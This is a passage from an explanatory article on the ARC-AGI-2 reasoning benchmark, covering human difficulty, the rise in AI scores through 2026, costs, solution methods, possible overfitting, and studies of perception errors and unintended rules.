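
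But they warn that similar-looking tests can require different abilities. Raven's is multiple-choice, while an ARC solver has to build the whole answer, search through more possibilities and get used to unusual grids of coloured cells. A person could understand the rule and still fail by losing track of an object or misplacing one cell.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou also object that ARC covers too little of fluid intelligence. In a widely accepted theory of human abilities, fluid reasoning includes deductive, quantitative and inductive reasoning, but ARC tests only inductive reasoning, or inferring a rule from examples. They also doubt that a general test of intelligence should leave out language, since people do much of their reasoning in words.

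A study comparing ARC-AGI-2 with established tests would resolve some of these doubts, but only as they apply to people. Chollet himself argued in 2019 that human IQ tests are not a sound basis for evaluating AI. A puzzle that requires fresh reasoning from a person who has never seen one like it can require much less from a system trained on millions of similar ones.

### Whether the puzzles are easy for humans

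ARC-AGI-2 is easy for humans in the sense that untrained people can solve the puzzles, usually within minutes, but the average person fails about four attempts in ten. Yarrow's proposed standard, tasks that people can do nearly 100% of the time, would exclude many of the puzzles.

ARC Prize also claimed at launch that ARC-AGI-2 kept "the same relative ease for humans", but the makers' own reports contradict this. Chollet and colleagues write that people could solve many ARC-AGI-1 tasks almost instantly, while every ARC-AGI-2 task takes deliberate thought. *ARC-AGI-3* gives average times of about 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 300 seconds for ARC-AGI-2 tasks.

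The makers of ARC-AGI-2 thought ARC-AGI-1 couldn't measure the upper range of human ability, because highly intelligent people could solve over 97% of it without much effort. Fixing that fault meant including harder puzzles that many people fail, which conflicts with the claim that ARC-AGI-2 is easy for humans.

By any of these measures, people far outscored AI models at launch. No leading model had scored above 5% by May 2025, far below even the 53% estimate for people. But the competition's 85% target is well above the average human score, so an AI system could outscore the average person and still fall far short of the prize.

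## What the scores of AI systems show

AI systems' scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from under 5% in May 2025 to over 95% in November 2026. Models may have become better at reasoning about new problems, or developers may have fixed a weakness that the test exposed.

### The scores from launch to December 2026

In the 2025 contest, the top three teams scored 24.03%, 16.53% and 12.64% on the private set, according to ARC Prize. NVARC, a team of two NVIDIA researchers, won.

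Commercial models, which the contest excluded, did better on the semi-private set. ARC Prize's analysis of the year's results (2025) listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as the best of them, at 37.6%. The startup Poetiq built a system around Google's Gemini 3 Pro that raised the model's score from 31% to 54%. Later in December, OpenAI reported 52.9% for GPT-5.2, up from 17.6% for GPT-5.1, according to figures compiled by IntuitionLabs. Poetiq then used GPT-5.2 to reach 75% on the public set, at under $8 a task, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025).

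Commercial models had passed 85% by the following summer. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 89.2% for Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 on 17 November. These are probably scores on the semi-private set, since the table's figure for one DeepSeek model exactly matches that model's semi-private score.

Four contest teams passed 85% on the private set in December 2026. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25%, and Tufa Labs came second, as Faisal reports.

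| Date | System | Set | Score | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | o3-preview, cheaper setting | Estimate | 4% | $200 | $5,000 |
| December 2025 | NVARC | Private | 24% | $0.20 | $0.83 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Semi-private | 37.6% | $2.20 | $5.85 |
| December 2025 | Poetiq with Gemini 3 Pro | Semi-private | 54% | $31 | $57 |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | Semi-private | 61.4% | $0.04 | $0.07 |

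The last column is the cost per task divided by the score. The DeepSeek figures come from ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*, and anyone can download that model. The $5,000 for o3-preview is a very rough estimate. At the foundation's later price estimate of $26 a task, it would be $650, still about 10,000 times the DeepSeek figure.

The fall in cost matters because the makers had warned that anyone with unlimited money could solve any ARC puzzle by brute force. Brute force on that scale can't explain a score of 61% at four cents a task. The contest entries were cheap too. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives their compute budget as $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each, well below the $2.50 in the conditions announced at launch.

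### How the systems solve the puzzles

Reasoning for longer raises scores. DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 scored 46% at its low effort setting, 56% at high and 61.4% at maximum. But models often reason longer than necessary. On one ARC task, Gemini 3 Pro needed 96 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000.

Developers also built loops that propose a rule, check it and revise it. This method suits ARC puzzles because a correct rule must turn every demonstration input into its output, so a system can test a rule before it answers. Poetiq's system has the model write a program for each puzzle, runs the program, fixes any errors and combines the results of several independent runs. Berman's *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* describes a loop that writes instructions in plain English instead of code. Copies of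 the model Grok 4 follow each set of instructions on the demonstrations, and the most accurate sets become the starting point for new ones, up to 40 per puzzle.

Poetiq's loop added 23 percentage points to Gemini 3 Pro's score without retraining the model, so extra training on ARC puzzles can't explain that gain. The gain was expensive, at about $130 per additional puzzle solved. The method also depends on a reliable way to check answers. ARC Prize wrote in 2025 that AI could reliably automate tasks if the model had enough knowledge of the field and the task gave verifiable feedback. Many problems outside the test don't come with worked examples to check an answer against.

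The best entries in the 2025 contest relied on specialized training. NVARC adapted a small language model, with four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), by training it on many synthetic puzzles. It then trained the model further on each test puzzle's demonstrations, a method called test-time adaptation. The runners-up, the ARChitects, trained a model to fill in the hidden cells of an output grid and then repeatedly improve its guesses.

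Faisal attributes the 2026 gains to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, but does not describe how Chen's winning system works. All the winning solutions are open source.

### Memorized answers or practice on similar puzzles

Memorized answers can't explain the contest results, because the foundation keeps the private puzzles secret and the entries run offline. The semi-private set is less secure, but the best score on it is only about five points higher than Chen's score on the private set, so leaks probably account for little of the commercial models' success.

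Comparing public and hidden scores is another way to look for memorization. Poetiq observed, according to The Decoder, that many language models do much worse on semi-private puzzles than on public ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 shows no sign of such a drop on ARC-AGI-2. It solved 18 of the first 30 public puzzles (60%) in ARC Prize's alphabetical list at maximum effort, and it scored 61.4% on the semi-private set. However, a sample of 30 puzzles is only large enough to reveal a large gap.

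Practice on similar puzzles is much harder to rule out. As evidence that models had overfitted in this way, ARC Prize cites a remark that Gemini 3 Deep Think made while solving a puzzle. ARC Prize gives models each grid as rows of numbers, and its instructions mention neither ARC nor colours, but the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers.

This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC material, but not that the training taught it to solve the puzzles. ARC data has been public since 2019, so a model could have picked up the colour code from ordinary web pages. ARC Prize thinks this kind of overfitting helps models but says it doesn't know by how much. Comparing two otherwise identical models, one trained with ARC-like puzzles and one without, would measure the effect directly.

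Selecting puzzles that AI failed would have lowered the scores at launch, and so made the rise since then look larger than the underlying improvement. But it can't have inflated the later score of 95.8%. A model that solves nearly every puzzle in the set has overcome the weaknesses the makers targeted, whether by reasoning better or by practising.

### Small systems built for ARC

Some systems have trained only on ARC puzzles. They can't do the other tasks a language model can, so their scores show how well a system can solve these puzzles without broader abilities.

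| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 45% | 8% |
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% | 4% |
| Vakde's transformer | Not given | 44% | 7% |

The Tiny Recursive Model starts with a guess at the answer and improves it in up to 16 steps. CompressARC begins each puzzle with random parameters and trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes, looking for the most compact description of it. Vakde trained the third system, described in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card.

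These results count against the idea that ARC-AGI-2 exploits some quirk of language models. None of the three systems is a language model, yet each scored a fifth or a sixth as high on ARC-AGI-2 as on ARC-AGI-1, while the average human score hardly changed. OpenAI's o3 had a larger drop, as it might if the puzzles were also selected because reasoning models fail them, but its ARC-AGI-2 score was too low to be reliable.

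By 2026, specialized systems could solve a good part of the test. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. Case and Danger report in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that a program search with no neural network scored 13.33% on the public set, using 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. It reached that score even though the test's makers had removed the tasks that brute-force program search solved in 2020. However, it is less crude than the 2020 methods because it uses hand-built detectors for core knowledge to guide the search. Combined with NVARC's system, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard.

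A system can score about a third on ARC-AGI-2 without any broad ability. Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, though, a small system may deserve more credit for its score than a large one, because it had far less practice. Vakde chose ARC for this reason, to test how much a model can learn from about a thousand puzzles.

Vakde also says that every concept needed in the evaluation puzzles appears in the training puzzles. If so, ARC-AGI-2 mostly tests whether a system can combine familiar ideas in new ways. The generalization difficulty in Chollet's formula would then be well below one for a system that had learned those ideas in training.

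### Results on other tests

Models have also made large gains outside ARC-AGI-2, which we wouldn't expect if their scores on it had risen only because developers targeted it. ARC Prize noted in 2025 that the same kind of reasoning system had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a perfect score at an international programming contest. According to Faisal, ARC Prize's December 2026 results cited AI's part in proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and of a result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Practice on coloured grids can't account for these achievements. They show that reasoning improved generally, but not how much of the rise on ARC-AGI-2 this improvement explains.

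Scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 rise together. In ARC Prize's table for June to November 2026, the 13 entries that scored at least 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, all from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, scored at least 89% on ARC-AGI-2. No other entry exceeded 85% on ARC-AGI-2. This suggests that the two tests measure much the same thing, but it does little to show what that thing is, because practice on coloured grids would raise both scores.

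ARC-AGI-3 is more informative because its games have a different format. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026 but 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3. A high score on the puzzles therefore did not mean that a model could explore an unfamiliar game and work out its goal. But every model that scored above 11% on ARC-AGI-3 had scored at least 83% on ARC-AGI-2, so the games may require whatever the puzzles measure, among other things.

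The gap between the tests then closed quickly. GPT-6 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 in September, and GPT-6.2 reached 100% in November.

Some of these scores depend heavily on the software around the model. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter that carries its reasoning from one move to the next, but 70.3% under the foundation's standard setup. Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without one. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 are therefore reliably comparable only when the models ran under the same conditions. Even so, 70.3% under the standard setup is far above the 0.26% that the foundation reported for frontier AI in March. Because the games are unlike the grid puzzles, this rise is evidence of real improvement, although developers could have trained their models on similar games too.

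### Whether models fail at seeing or at reasoning

A model can fail a puzzle because it misreads the grid, even if it could have worked out the rule. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* that such misreading explains most failures on puzzles of this kind. Instead of ARC-AGI-2 itself, they used three related sets: Mini-ARC, which has grid puzzles, and ACRE and Bongard-LOGO, which ask about pictures.

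In the first of two stages, a model described each picture separately in words, so its descriptions could not reveal a pattern that ran across several pictures. In the second stage, a model received the descriptions with the pictures and looked for the rule.

The same model did significantly better when it described the puzzle first and then reasoned from the description than when it tried to solve the puzzle directly. When a strong model wrote the descriptions and a weaker one did the reasoning, the pair came close to the strong model working alone. Wang and colleagues also read the models' reasoning and traced about 80% of failures to perception errors.

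The 80% figure may overstate how much misreading grids holds models back. Wang and colleagues assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong, so if a model misread a grid and would also have missed the rule, they counted only the misreading.

The finding also applies mainly to models that work from images, but ARC evaluations usually give models the grids as numbers, which are much easier for current models. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) found that turning ARC-AGI grids into images lowered models' scores.

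People, by contrast, find an ARC puzzle far harder when it appears as rows of numbers, as Wang and colleagues point out. The people tested on ARC-AGI-2 saw coloured grids. Part of the gap between human and AI scores at launch may therefore have come from how well each could read the puzzles, especially since the makers had enlarged the grids. Better reading could also explain some of the later rise in AI scores.

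### Correct answers from unintended rules

A model can also produce the right grid for a reason the puzzle's designer didn't intend. Beger, Yi and colleagues studied this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), using ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles in the ARC format. It has 30 puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as inside and outside.

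Researchers asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 for both an output grid and the rule behind it, allowing one attempt per puzzle. They then judged by hand whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the demonstrations, or wrong. They compared the results with data from people who had solved the same puzzles as images.

| Solver | Grids as numbers | Grids as images |
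|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% |
| People | Not tested | 73.0% |

These are the models' scores at medium effort without programming tools. With tools, o3 reached 29.2% on images, partly because it could use image-processing software to read the grids.

When o3 read the grids as numbers, it scored slightly higher than people. But even the best models gave the intended rule considerably less often than people. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the values that appeared least often and return the second smallest. That rule fitted the demonstrations and produced the correct grid, so Claude's answer earned full marks.

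Such rules break when an irrelevant detail changes. The numbers that stand for colours are arbitrary, so swapping two colours throughout the puzzle could make Claude's rule fail, while "take the middle one" would still work. In these cases, accuracy overstates how well a model has understood the idea behind the puzzle.

Beger and colleagues found that, on tasks presented as images, the models' low accuracy instead understated what they had understood. The models often described the intended rule but failed to draw the grid correctly.

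Stated rules are an imperfect guide to how a model reached its answer, but Beger and colleagues found that the output grid matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases they examined.

The results may not carry over to ARC-AGI-2. The models date from 2025, and each ConceptARC puzzle is based on one simple idea, which makes it easier for an unintended rule to give the right answer. On ARC-AGI-2, an unintended rule would often have to reproduce the effects of several interacting rules across a large grid. It would probably give the right answer less often, so a high score on ARC-AGI-2 is better evidence that a model found the intended rules.
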